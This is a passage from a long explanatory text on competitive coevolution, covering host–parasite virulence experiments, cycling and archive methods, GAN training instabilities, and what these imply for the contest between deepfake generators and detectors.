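Cartlidge tried this with a bias of 0.9 for the parasites and 0.5 for the hosts. Under the ordinary method, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and did not recover. With v = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged for the whole run, and both finished with more ones than drift alone would have produced.

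Lower virulence can prevent disengagement but cannot end it. Switching to v = 0.75 after the populations had disengaged made no difference. By then every parasite won every contest, so x was 1 for all of them and they all got the same fitness score, 0.89. Cartlidge also started 30 runs at each of three values of v with the populations already disengaged, and the time until they first re-engaged did not depend on v.

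Lowering v also has a drawback, since hosts that face weaker opponents are under less pressure to improve. To measure this, Cartlidge made the strings of a single population compete with each other, so that disengagement was practically impossible. The average string reached 99.1 ones with v = 1, 94.8 with v = 0.75 and only 75.1 with v = 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest v that keeps the two sides engaged, which depends on how unequal they are.

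Reduced virulence may also help in tasks less simple than this game. In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock returned to sorting networks, this time for 13 numbers. Reduced virulence clearly improved the networks when each population had 25 members, but helped less and less as the populations grew. This fits the idea that it works by preventing disengagement, because a large population is less likely to lose every contest. They call the results suggestive but not conclusive, because it is hard to see exactly what happens in such a complicated task.

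### Setting the virulence automatically

A fixed v has an obvious drawback: one side's advantage can grow, shrink or reverse during a run. Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud (2011), in *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization*, let the program adjust v as it goes. In each generation t,

v(t+1) = v(t) + Δ(t), with Δ(t) = μΔ(t−1) + α(1 − μ)(τ − X(t)).

X is the population's average score and τ is its target, 0.56. If the average is above the target, v falls and the parasites get less credit for winning everything. The learning rate α is 0.0125, and μ (0.3) carries over part of the previous change to smooth the changes in v. With these settings, v adjusts slowly. If the average score stayed at 0.8, v would fall by 0.003 per generation and take about 80 generations to get from 1 to 0.75. Still, Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud found the method more efficient than a fixed v on sorting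 networks and maze-navigation programs.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's alternative, substitution of the fittest, is cruder. It measures the gap δ between the two populations' average scores, which is 0 if they are evenly matched and 1 if one side wins everything. Whenever the gap has grown since the last generation, the program replaces some of the losing population's worst members with copies of its best, and some of the winning population's best members with copies of its worst. In a population of n, it replaces nδ^(1/δ) members, rounded up. For 25 strings, that means one string at a gap of 0.2, seven at 0.5 and 19 at 0.8, so the method replaces few members in a close contest and most of them in a lopsided one.

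In a later comparison, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge ran the "greater than" game 100 times, for 1,000 generations each, with every one of 55 pairs of biases:

- With substitution, the populations stayed in contact in all 100 trials for 35 of the pairs. With automatic virulence they did so for 22, and with a fixed v for 11.
- All three methods found a string with 100 ones about equally often.
- All three had trouble when the parasites' bias was very high and the hosts' was much lower. With 1.0 for the parasites and 0.5 for the hosts, the populations under automatic virulence tended to reach 100 ones first and then disengage around generation 850 to 900.

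Since Cartlidge helped to develop all three methods, the comparison is probably fair. Substitution also has no settings to tune, which helps when nobody knows beforehand which side is stronger. But the second result suggests that keeping the two sides engaged is not enough, since much better engagement did not increase the number of perfect strings. The third result suggests that clever rules for choosing parents may not be enough either when one side's task is much harder.

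### Do natural parasites become milder?

Reduced virulence takes its name from biology, where a parasite that kills its host too quickly may have no chance to spread. The textbook case is myxoma, a virus that scientists released in Australia in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years the death rate dropped, partly because the rabbits had become more resistant and partly because the virus had become milder. Cartlidge describes how researchers separated the two effects by giving the 1957 Australian virus to rabbits from South America. Fewer died than from the 1950 virus.

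According to Science (2003), myxoma's decline in virulence stopped after a few years, when the virus was still lethal to many rabbits. Many biologists had thought that all parasites become milder as they adapt to their hosts. Mosquitoes pick up myxoma from open sores, so a strain that kills very fast has little time to spread, while a very mild one causes few sores and the rabbit soon recovers. Virulence settled between these extremes. It settled at a deadlier level in Britain, where fleas carry the virus and depend more on open sores, than in Australia.

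Even this trade-off may not be a reliable guide. The biologists James Bull and Dieter Ebert argue that most of the evidence for it comes from unnatural situations. They include myxoma because the Australian rabbits had never been exposed to the virus before. Paul Ewald, who defends the idea, points to cholera in the 1990s. Strains in Chile, which had clean water, produced less and less toxin, while more toxic strains prevailed in Ecuador, where sanitation was poor. Both sides accept that a parasite can also evolve to be deadlier.

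So parasites evolve to be mild only where mildness helps them spread. In the computer experiments, they are mild because a programmer changed the rewards to get better hosts. An engineer who trains a detector against a generator can do the same, for example by favouring fakes that the current detector catches some of the time. Outside the laboratory, nobody sets the rewards for both sides, and a forger whose fakes always get through has no reason to make them easier to catch.

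### What a generator can learn from a detector

Nothing in these experiments involved real fakes, so what they imply for detectors is a matter of inference.

Suppose that a forger tries out images on a detector that only answers "real" or "fake". If the detector is perfect, every attempt gets the same answer. The forger may have made a thousand versions, some of them much closer to passing than others, but can't tell which. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer that comes out "yes" with probability p carries on average

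H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit if half of the attempts pass, 0.08 bits if one in a hundred passes, and nothing if none do. A forger in the last position is like the hosts that lost all five contests.

Two things make the forger's position better than that. The first is that many detectors also return a score. An image that the detector rates 97% likely to be fake is closer to passing than one it rates 99%, so a forger can improve step by step even while every version fails. A detector that gives only a verdict therefore reveals less, although someone who has to decide what to do about a flagged essay might well want to see the score. (In generative adversarial networks the generator gets an even more detailed signal, but that signal can fade away too if the detecting network becomes too good.)

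Real detectors are also far from perfect. BitMind's video model, for example, missed most of the fake clips from social media at a strict threshold, so forgers who face a detector like it have many successful fakes to learn from.

A generator whose output is always caught also changes differently from a disengaged population. In the game, the losing hosts drift in whatever direction mutation favours, which takes them further from the parasites. Commercial generators keep getting more realistic even if none of their output fools a detector, much as if mutation were biased towards the opponent. A detector that catches everything this year could therefore be back in a close contest next year, even if no forger has learned from it.

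Disengagement was a problem for Hillis's successors because they wanted both sides to keep improving. A company that sells detectors only wants to beat the forgers, but if its detector catches every fake in its collection, the company can't tell where the detector is weak. It may first learn of a weakness from a successful fraud.

### The fakes that nobody labels

A detector that is losing badly is in a better position than a losing host, which gets a score of zero and no information about what to change. Developers train a detector on items they have labelled as real or fake, so each fake it misses indicates which way to adjust its score. Even a detector that misses every image from a new generator can learn from a few thousand labelled examples, as long as the generator's images differ in some way from genuine photographs.

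A detector developer can make as many labelled fakes as it likes with any generator it can download or rent, but not with one that a criminal group has modified and keeps to itself. For a private generator like that, the developer depends on fakes found in use, and the detector influences which of those fakes anyone notices.

In the earlier example, a platform has 100 fakes among 10,000 items, and its detector flags 585 items, including 90 of the fakes. If reviewers check every flagged item, they will confirm 90 fakes. The other 10 are among the 9,415 unflagged items, which nobody reviews. Reviewers who checked those at random would find about one fake in every 940 items.

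Now suppose somebody uploads another 100 fakes from a new generator and the detector flags none of them. The reviewers still confirm 90 fakes, so the platform's records look the same as before, although the detector now misses 110 fakes instead of 10. If the company retrains the detector on its confirmed fakes, the new training data will contain more of the kinds it already catches and none of the new kind. The detector could even get worse if the company uses unflagged uploads as examples of genuine material, because the missed fakes would then be labeled as genuine.

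Some missed fakes come to light in other ways. Customers who have lost money tell their bank, and a person shown in a fake video may complain. But when a student hands in a chatbot's essay and gets a good grade, nobody involved has a reason to report it. Random checks of unflagged items would help in principle, but they would take hundreds of reviews for each fake found, and reviewers would have to recognise fakes that the detector missed.

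## Why do competing populations go round in circles?

A developer who finds and labels every fake that a detector missed may still make no lasting progress. The detector and the generator can both keep changing without either getting better overall, as hosts and parasites can under fluctuating selection. Researchers call this cycling when it happens between competing programs.

Competing populations usually go round in circles because of intransitivity, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If two players take turns switching to whatever beats the other's last move, they will alternate wins forever without getting better at the game.

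Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, put this into a very simple game, the intransitive numbers game. Each player is a pair of numbers. Two players compare only the number on which they are closer, and the higher one wins. For example:

- (1, 0) beats (0, 2), because their first numbers are closer and 1 is more than 0.
- (0, 2) beats (3, 1), because their second numbers are closer and 2 is more than 1.
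- (3, 1) beats (1, 0), because their second numbers are closer and 1 is more than 0.

The obvious way for a player to improve is to raise both numbers, but it can also win three times in a row and end up where it started.

Intransitivity makes cycling possible but not certain. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals studied a very simple algorithm that makes small random changes to a single player and keeps each new version that beats the old one. In the numbers game, half of all small changes win. Half of these winning changes raise both numbers, and the rest raise one number but lower the other by more. The gains from the first kind outweigh the net losses from the second, so the player improves at a steady average speed despite the cycling.

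Funes and Pujals also proved that in a perfectly balanced game, where the winning changes cancel out, the player wanders at random, even in a larger population. In some other games, changes that win in the short term lead to players that almost always lose to their ancestors.

Many real games have both progress and loops. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2020) compares games such as Go and StarCraft II to a spinning top. Height on the top represents skill, and the top's width at each height represents the number of loops among strategies of that skill.

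### Hosts that chase parasites

Cartlidge and Bullock designed a matching game in which hosts chase parasites back and forth. Hosts and parasites are strings of 100 bits. The host tries to match the parasite's bits and the parasite tries to avoid a match, but each contest covers only the positions where the parasite has a 1 or only those where it has a 0. If the parasite has x ones, the chance that the contest is about ones is

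p = ½(1 + tanh((x − 50)/7)),

which is 50% for a parasite with 50 ones and 88% for one with 57. The host wins if it matches at least 30 positions.

Suppose most parasites have slightly more ones than zeros. Hosts then do best by collecting ones, since a host made entirely of ones matches every 1 that a parasite has. Parasites respond by collecting zeros, which makes contests about zeros more likely, and the all-ones hosts lose. The host population switches to zeros, the parasites go back to ones, and the cycle repeats. A host that tries to match both ones and zeros does poorly. With 50 ones in random places, it matches a parasite with 50 ones at only 25 positions on average, whether the contest is about ones or zeros.

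One of the two remedies Cartlidge and Bullock tried was resource sharing, which divides the credit for beating an opponent among everyone who beat it, so a rare win is worth more. This stopped the cycling, but the hosts split into two camps, each specialising in one half of the game. Together the camps won about half of their contests, and each host remained very vulnerable in the half of the game it didn't specialise in.

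With the other remedy, reduced virulence (v = 0.5), the hosts became generalists that could match some parasites in either half. Cartlidge and Bullock show one typical run for each method, so the result is mainly illustrative.

Platforms could also divide between detectors with different strengths. If half of all platforms use a product that is good at detecting fake faces and half use one that is good at detecting fake backgrounds, the share of fakes caught might stay at 50% for years. A forger who knows which product a platform uses could still get past it every time.

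### A detector that looks for one flaw

Suppose fake photographs can have three flaws: misshapen hands, wrong shadows and garbled lettering. A detector can look for only one of them. The generator's developers always fix the flaw that the current detector looks for, but they can keep only two flaws fixed at once, so each new fix undoes their oldest one.

- In year 1, the fakes have misshapen hands. The detector looks for these and catches every fake.
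- In year 2, the generator makes good hands but wrong shadows. The old detector misses every fake, so an update looks for shadows instead.
- In year 3, the shadows are right but the lettering is garbled, and the detector switches to lettering.
- In year 4, the lettering is right but the hands are misshapen again. The detector goes back to looking at hands, and both sides are where they were in year 1.

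Each update was a real improvement against the fakes of its day, but the year-4 detector is the same as the year-1 detector.

A detector that keeps checking for all three flaws ends the loop, because every version of the generator has one of them. But the extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs and their errors are independent, the three together wrongly flag about 3%.

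The loop also depends on the generator's developers losing their old fixes. If they could fix all three flaws at once, their fakes would get past even the detector that checks for all of them, and the loop would end with the generator winning.

### How to tell progress from circling

To notice the loop, the company in this example would have to test its detectors against generators from different years, much as biologists do when they thaw old bacteria and viruses. If it tested each detector only on fakes from the same year, the detector would catch every fake and the loop would not show.

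In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a plot of "current individual versus ancestral opponents" for evolving programs. It shows how the best individual of each generation does against the best opponents of that generation and all earlier ones. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano added the later generations, so that the best individual of each generation meets the best opponents of every generation. They call this a master tournament.

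If both sides make lasting progress, the results look like this:

| | Year-1 fakes | Year-2 fakes | Year-3 fakes | Year-4 fakes | Year-5 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-1 detector | caught | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Year-2 detector | caught | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Year-3 detector | caught | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| Year-4 detector | caught | caught | caught | caught | missed |
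| Year-5 detector | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught |

The detector that looks for one flaw at a time produces this table instead:

| | Year-1 fakes | Year-2 fakes | Year-3 fakes | Year-4 fakes | Year-5 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-1 detector | caught | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| Year-2 detector | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| Year-3 detector | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed |
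| Year-4 detector | caught | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| Year-5 detector | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |

The two tables match on the diagonal, where the detector and the fakes come from the same year. Below the diagonal, the detectors that make lasting progress catch all older fakes, while the cycling ones miss most of them. Another sign of cycling is that an old detector starts to work again without an update, as the year-1 detector does in year 4.

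Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 plots in the literature, none of which had the regular diagonal bands of the second table. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular pattern of blocks and lines like a tartan.

Cartlidge and Bullock produced the bands by evolving rock-paper-scissors players, which completed a cycle about every 40 generations. Irregular cycling produced a tartan pattern instead, and random drift can produce one too. Some researchers had treated tartan patterns as evidence of cycling, but this is unsafe unless they also check which strategies evolved.

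A full tournament also takes a lot of computation, since 500 generations require 250,000 contests. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon used only about every tenth generation, which cut the number to 2,500 and still showed the long-term trends.

Even a perfect table describes only one history. In *Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon distinguish local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, from historical progress, which is improvement against past opponents, and global progress, which is improvement against all possible opponents. A detector can make historical progress for years, catching more and more of the fakes in its developer's collection, and still fail on a generator whose fakes are unlike any of those.

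### Robots that evolved against past champions

Nolfi and Floreano's robots cycled in much the same way as the invented detector. In their simulation, a predator robot chased a prey robot around a square arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera, while the prey could move twice as fast but had sensors with a range of only 3 to 4 centimetres. Each robot faced the best opponents of the previous ten generations.

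The two populations moved around a loop of four strategies:

- Predators that chased the prey beat prey that stayed still near a wall.
- Prey that kept moving fast beat predators that chased them.
- Predators that waited for the prey to come close beat fast-moving prey.
- Prey that stayed still beat predators that waited.

In the best of ten runs, the prey began to move fast in generation 21, abandoned this strategy 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. On average across all ten runs, later robots did no better in the master tournament than earlier ones.

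*New methods for competitive coevolution* (Rosin and Belew, 1997) had proposed a remedy called the hall of fame. The program saves the best individual of every generation and tests new individuals against opponents drawn from the whole collection. When Nolfi and Floreano tried this, both populations improved steadily. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before, but now evolution refined a strategy instead of replacing it. These robots also tended to beat robots that had evolved without the hall of fame, though by less than expected from the master tournament.

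Nolfi and Floreano then gave the prey a wide-angle camera. With better eyesight, the populations made lasting progress even without a hall of fame. Adding one still improved the results in the master tournament. But when robots from the two methods competed, those that evolved without the hall of fame tended to win. The results varied a lot between runs, and the hall-of-fame predators were an exception because they did better against the other method's prey than against their own.

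A likely reason is that new opponents matter less as the collection grows. After 100 generations, a random draw of ten opponents includes the latest champion only about one time in ten. Selection therefore mostly rewards robots for beating old opponents. Miconi and Channon call this "ossification". A detector has the same problem if its developer trains it on equal numbers of fakes from 50 generators, because the newest generator then supplies only 2% of the fakes.

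The camera experiment also suggests that the prey had cycled because their sensors were poor. They could not get much better at either strategy, so they could respond to a good predator only by switching. A detector may have to keep switching cues for a similar reason if it receives only small, compressed copies of images and can't get better at detecting a particular cue.

### What to keep in the archive

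A hall of fame keeps every champion, including many that are no longer useful. A Pareto archive drops an individual if another one is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In the numbers game, (3, 1) is better than (1, 0) on both numbers, so the archive drops (1, 0). It keeps both (3, 1) and (0, 2), because each is better on one number. The loop disappears because the archive never ranks either of those two above the other.

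This requires knowing what the separate respects are. Bucci and Pollack showed in *Focusing versus Intransitivity* that a large class of coevolution problems closely resembles the numbers game, possibly with more than two numbers per player. Jaśkowski and Krawiec describe in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution* how to extract these respects, or dimensions, for at least some problems. In the detector example, the dimensions would be hands, shadows and lettering. The archive would keep the three detectors that each find one flaw until a detector that finds all three replaced them. With dozens of dimensions, however, hardly any individual is at least as good as another in every respect, so the archive has to keep almost everything.

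In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared four methods on another pair of predator and prey robots, with ten long runs per method. To estimate global progress, they let the champions of all 40 runs play each other. A predator scores close to 1 if it catches the prey at once and 0 if it never does, and the prey gets 1 minus that score.

| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
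|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive that drops dominated opponents | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Hall of fame shared by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist method, with no archive | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Dropping dominated opponents made no statistically significant difference. Sharing the hall of fame between populations did help, probably because the opponents were more varied.

The Generalist method has 80 robots on each side and trains copies of ten of them against ten opponents. After 20 generations, it tests the copies against all 80 opponents, including those they did not train against. A copy joins the population only if it outperforms one of the worst robots there. This was the only method whose robots improved in every phase of the experiment. Nolfi helped invent the method, and the comparison covers only one game, so other groups should repeat the comparison before anyone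 relies on the ranking.

A detector company could do something similar by keeping a few generators out of the training data and rejecting any update that does worse on them. That would catch some of the updates that improve detection of this year's fakes but make it worse for others.

### Keeping a good strategy

Populations can also lose a good strategy through mutation. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, worked out how much mutation is too much. A strict Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, such that either side does worse if it alone changes. Let γ be the share of host-parasite pairs that are at the equilibrium, and q the chance that mutation leaves such a pair unchanged. For games with one such equilibrium, a particular algorithm is very likely to keep that share if

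q > 1/(3√γ − 2γ)².

If half of the pairs are at the equilibrium, q has to be about 80%, which allows mutation to change roughly one offspring in ten on each side. The equilibrium then lasts for a time that grows exponentially with population size. When Benford and Lehre tested two algorithms on three games with populations of 10,000, the populations lost the equilibrium at a point within the bounds they had derived.

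The guarantee does not protect a good strategy that has only just appeared, because the formula requires q to be more than 100% when fewer than a quarter of the pairs are at the equilibrium. It also does not apply to the many cycling games that have no strict equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, at least one player could always do better by changing strategy, and the same is true of the one-flaw detector and its generator.

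The choice of opponents also affects how quickly a population improves. In *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, Benford and Lehre (2025) analyse a board game with n stages. An algorithm that evolves players against each other probably finds perfect play within roughly n² contests, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas one that uses only random opponents almost certainly needs exponentially many. Random opponents are varied, but they make so many mistakes that a player can usually win despite an early error, so selection does little to remove the error. For much the same reason, crude fakes are likely to be poor training material for a detector, however varied they are.

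### Programs that must beat all their predecessors

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran such a contest between programs written by a language model. The programs, known as warriors, play Core War, a 1984 game in which they share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the model (GPT-4.1 mini) repeatedly rewrites warriors, and the one that does best against all previous winners joins the opponents for the next round.

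A single round produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. For 96.3% of the opponents, at least one warrior won or drew, but the average warrior did so against only 27.9%.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the full method from 96 different starting warriors and tested the results against 317 human-written warriors not used in the evolution. On average, the evolved warriors beat or tied with more of the human-written ones in later rounds. One evolved warrior beat 80% of them and beat or tied with 85%, but it is not typical, because Kumar and colleagues chose it as an example of a strong warrior.

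They also counted loops of three warriors in which each beat the next. There were 77% fewer loops when each new warrior had to beat up to ten previous winners than when it had to beat only the latest one. But the warriors became more general even when they faced only the latest winner, which fits Funes and Pujals's proof that a population can improve in an intransitive game.

Warriors from different runs also slowly came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Part of the slowdown within each run occurs because each new winner is a smaller fraction of the opponents than the one before, which also caused the trouble with Nolfi and Floreano's hall of fame. A detector developer can counter this by giving the newest fakes extra weight in training, but then has to check that the detector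 still catches the old ones.

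## Do neural networks trained against each other fail in the same ways?

The robots and Core War programs improved by selection, but neural networks usually learn from gradients. A gradient shows whether a small increase in each of a network's parameters (its internal numbers) would help or hurt, so there is information about what to change even when the network is losing. The generative adversarial network (GAN) is the purest test of whether this protects against disengagement and cycling, because its generator trains directly against a detecting network.

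Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator turns random numbers into images. The detecting network, or discriminator, sees real and generated images and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that image x is real. (For most detectors a high score means fake, but here it means real.) Both networks act on the same quantity:

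min_G max_D V = E_real[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))],

where E_real and E_gen are averages over real and generated images. V is high when real images score close to 1 and generated ones close to 0. The networks take turns: the discriminator adjusts its parameters to raise V, then the generator adjusts its own to lower it.

For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)),

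where p_real(x) and p_gen(x) are the probabilities of x among real and generated images. Suppose that an image is three times as likely to come from the real collection as from the generator. With equal numbers of both, it is 75% likely to be real, and 0.75 is the best score a discriminator can give it. (The image contributes p_real log D + p_gen log(1 − D) to V, and this is highest at D*.)

If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, D* is ½ for every image and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training produces such a generator if the networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change in the generator, but real networks do not meet these conditions.

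### When the discriminator is too good

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that a better discriminator gave the generator worse guidance, although in theory it should help. They trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generator's images already looked remarkably good. As the discriminator improved, the gradient that the generator would have learned from shrank by a factor of 100,000 within 4,000 steps in what they call the best case.

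The formula for V is part of the reason. A discriminator typically computes a raw score s and converts it to a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, so a fake that the discriminator rates 50% likely to be real gives the generator a signal of size 0.5, while a fake rated 0.1% gives only 0.001. A generator that is losing badly therefore learns almost nothing, which is another case of disengagement.

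Arjovsky and Bottou also showed why a perfect discriminator is usually possible. One common generator design turns 100 random numbers into 12,288 pixel values, so its images form a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. Real photographs probably do too. Two such sheets are like two curves on paper. They may run very close together, but they normally cross only at isolated points, so nearly every image on them lies on just one sheet. If a discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M is an upper bound on how strongly the images change with the generator's parameters.

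Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed the weak signal early in training and suggested that the generator maximise log D instead. The slope is then 1 − D, or 0.999 for the fake rated 0.1%. But Arjovsky and Bottou found that with this change the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and following them made the images noticeably worse.

### Two numbers that never settle

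Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to a GAN with one parameter on each side, the Dirac-GAN. All real data have the value 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives any number x the score ψx, where a higher score now means more suspicious. In the simplest version, the discriminator tries to raise ψθ and the generator tries to lower it. With step size h, and the generator moving first, the updates are

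θ_new = θ − hψ and ψ_new = ψ + hθ_new.

The equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the fakes are perfect and the discriminator treats all numbers alike. With h = 1 and a start at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the pair (θ, ψ) moves as follows:

| Step | Taking turns | Both at once | Taking turns, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0.5) |
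| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 2) | (−0.5, −0.25) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−4, 0) | (−0.25, −0.38) |
| 5 | (0, −1) | (−4, −4) | (0.13, −0.06) |
| 6 | (1, 0) | (0, −8) | (0.19, 0.16) |

When the networks take turns, the generator produces a perfect fake at step 2. The discriminator would not benefit from flattening its slope ψ at that point, because ψθ is 0 whatever ψ is. Since ψ is still 1, a lower number would look even less suspicious, and the generator overshoots to −1. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and after six steps both networks are back where they started.

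If both networks update at the same time, each using the other's old values, they spiral away from the equilibrium. Their distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + h²) per step, where h is the step size. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it.

Full-sized GANs can also cycle. In mode collapse, a generator makes only a few kinds of image, such as the digits 1, 7 and 9 instead of all ten digits. The discriminator learns to classify these as fake, and the generator may then switch to a few others.

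### Holding back the discriminator

Some remedies change the loss, the formula that scores the two networks. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) limits how fast the discriminator's score can change from one image to a slightly different one. The score then can't jump from "real" to "fake" and stay flat on both sides, so the generator can use the score's slope to improve even a poor fake. With this loss, the discriminator and generator no longer need to be carefully balanced during training.

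That addresses disengagement but not necessarily cycling. Mescheder and colleagues showed that a Wasserstein GAN generally fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN problem if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step, as is usual. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that a newer loss also cycles when used on its own.

Penalising the discriminator for steep slopes, a form of regularisation, stops the circling. In the Dirac-GAN, the penalty subtracts hγψ from each discriminator update. The last column of the table uses γ = 0.5, and both numbers shrink towards 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved that similar penalties make larger GANs settle under certain assumptions, provided they start close enough to an equilibrium. In their tests on photographs from a thousand categories and on large images of faces, GANs trained stably with the penalty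 but quickly collapsed without it.

Adding random noise to both real and generated images also works on the Dirac-GAN. Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed this because noise thickens the two sheets until they overlap, so no discriminator can separate them perfectly. Both the penalty and the noise handicap the discriminator to help the generator, much as reduced virulence handicapped the parasites to help the hosts.

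### Memory and populations

Another remedy is to replay old fakes. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) describes a network that makes computer-drawn images look more realistic. When its discriminator was trained only on the latest fakes, the generating network could reintroduce flaws that the discriminator no longer detected. The researchers therefore stored old fakes and drew half of the fakes in each training batch from the store. This is a hall of fame for images, except that the newest fakes always make up the other half, however large the history grows.

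Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, keep a single reference opponent and score each player partly against it and partly against current opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, their method got very close to the balanced strategy, while the same evolutionary algorithm without the reference drifted away from it. But in a version with 1,000 moves, their method closed only about 4% of the initial gap.

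In *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs*, Al-Dujaili, Schmiedlechner and colleagues (2018) borrowed from the evolutionary experiments. They point out that researchers in that field had studied most of these failures decades earlier under other names. Vanishing gradients, for instance, were known there as loss of gradients. Their system, Lipizzaner, puts a generator and a discriminator in each cell of a grid. Each network competes with those in its own cell and the four neighbouring ones, and successful networks spread from cell to cell. The system uses gradients instead of most random mutations. An ordinary GAN trained on celebrity faces collapsed and had not recovered ten generations later, while the same GAN inside Lipizzaner recovered in the next generation.

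Schmiedlechner, Ng and colleagues (2018), in *Lipizzaner*, then tested larger grids, using a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images (lower is better). On handwritten digits, they ran a single cell 2,880 times to give it about as much computing power as their largest grid. Its best score, 22.5, was worse than the worst score from an 8 × 8 grid, 21.5. On faces, grids of up to 4 × 4 were not significantly better than a single cell. The benefit may therefore be mostly protection against collapse.

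*Analyzing the Components of Distributed Coevolutionary GAN Training* (2020) compared Lipizzaner with two simpler versions. One oscillated sharply and ended up with worse images. The other improved more slowly than Lipizzaner but kept improving after Lipizzaner levelled off.

### Generators trained to fool separate detectors

A discriminator is part of the generator's own training. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, added separate detectors, which is closer to the situation of a forger. In each round they trained a set of face generators from scratch, then trained new detectors on the results. From the second round on, the generators also had to fool one frozen detector from every earlier round. The table shows the share of fakes that detectors caught, always on generators they had not trained on:

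| | Round-1 fakes | Round-2 fakes | Round-3 fakes | Round-4 fakes | Round-5 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-1 detectors | 99% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Round-2 detectors | 0% | 100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Round-3 detectors | 0% | 73% | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| Round-4 detectors | 0% | 87% | 18% | 93% | 2% |
| Round-5 detectors | 1% | 71% | 51% | 7% | 86% |

The detectors wrongly flagged at most 5% of real images. New detectors worked well in every round, though less well towards the end. Old detectors missed nearly all later fakes, and the generators evaded them without any loss of image quality.

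New detectors also missed nearly all fakes from round 1. Each had trained only on fakes from its own round, so a forger could have fooled them by going back to the oldest generator. In another version, the generators had to fool only the latest detector, and detectors from two rounds earlier could easily catch them. The generators were alternating between two sets of flaws, like the invented generator that kept undoing its oldest fix.

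The generators' advantage depended partly on the detector's design. Generators trained against a ResNet-50 detector also got past other ResNet-50 detectors, which caught only 5% of their fakes. But detectors of two other designs still caught 51% and 31%. A company might therefore gain some protection from a second, private detector with a different design.

### What happens when one side stops learning

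Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained neural networks to play a game in which an attacker designs enemy units and four defenders try to survive for as long as possible. After 500 games, defenders survived for 83 steps on average, compared with 19 when both sides moved at random. Hill describes their survival time as rising overall but dipping whenever the attacker found a new tactic. (The published curve is an illustration of this pattern, not data from a run.)

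Hill then trained each side against an opponent that never learned:

| | Both sides learn | Only this side learns |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which defenders spread out | 93% | 13% |
| Games in which defenders focus on one lane | 81% | 9% |
| Games in which the attacker strikes from both flanks | 94% | 14% |
| Games in which the attacker shields one unit with another | 98% | 21% |

The attacker's games were also shorter when only the attacker learned (14 steps instead of 83), so it had less time to use the two tactics. But even per step, it used them only about a quarter as often.

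Defenders that trained against the non-learning attacker stalled in their tactics but not in their results. They survived for 216 steps because simple play was enough. The non-learning opponents moved at random, so we can learn little from the experiment about training against a frozen but skilled opponent, such as the frozen parasites in Avida.

### Why most generators are not like this

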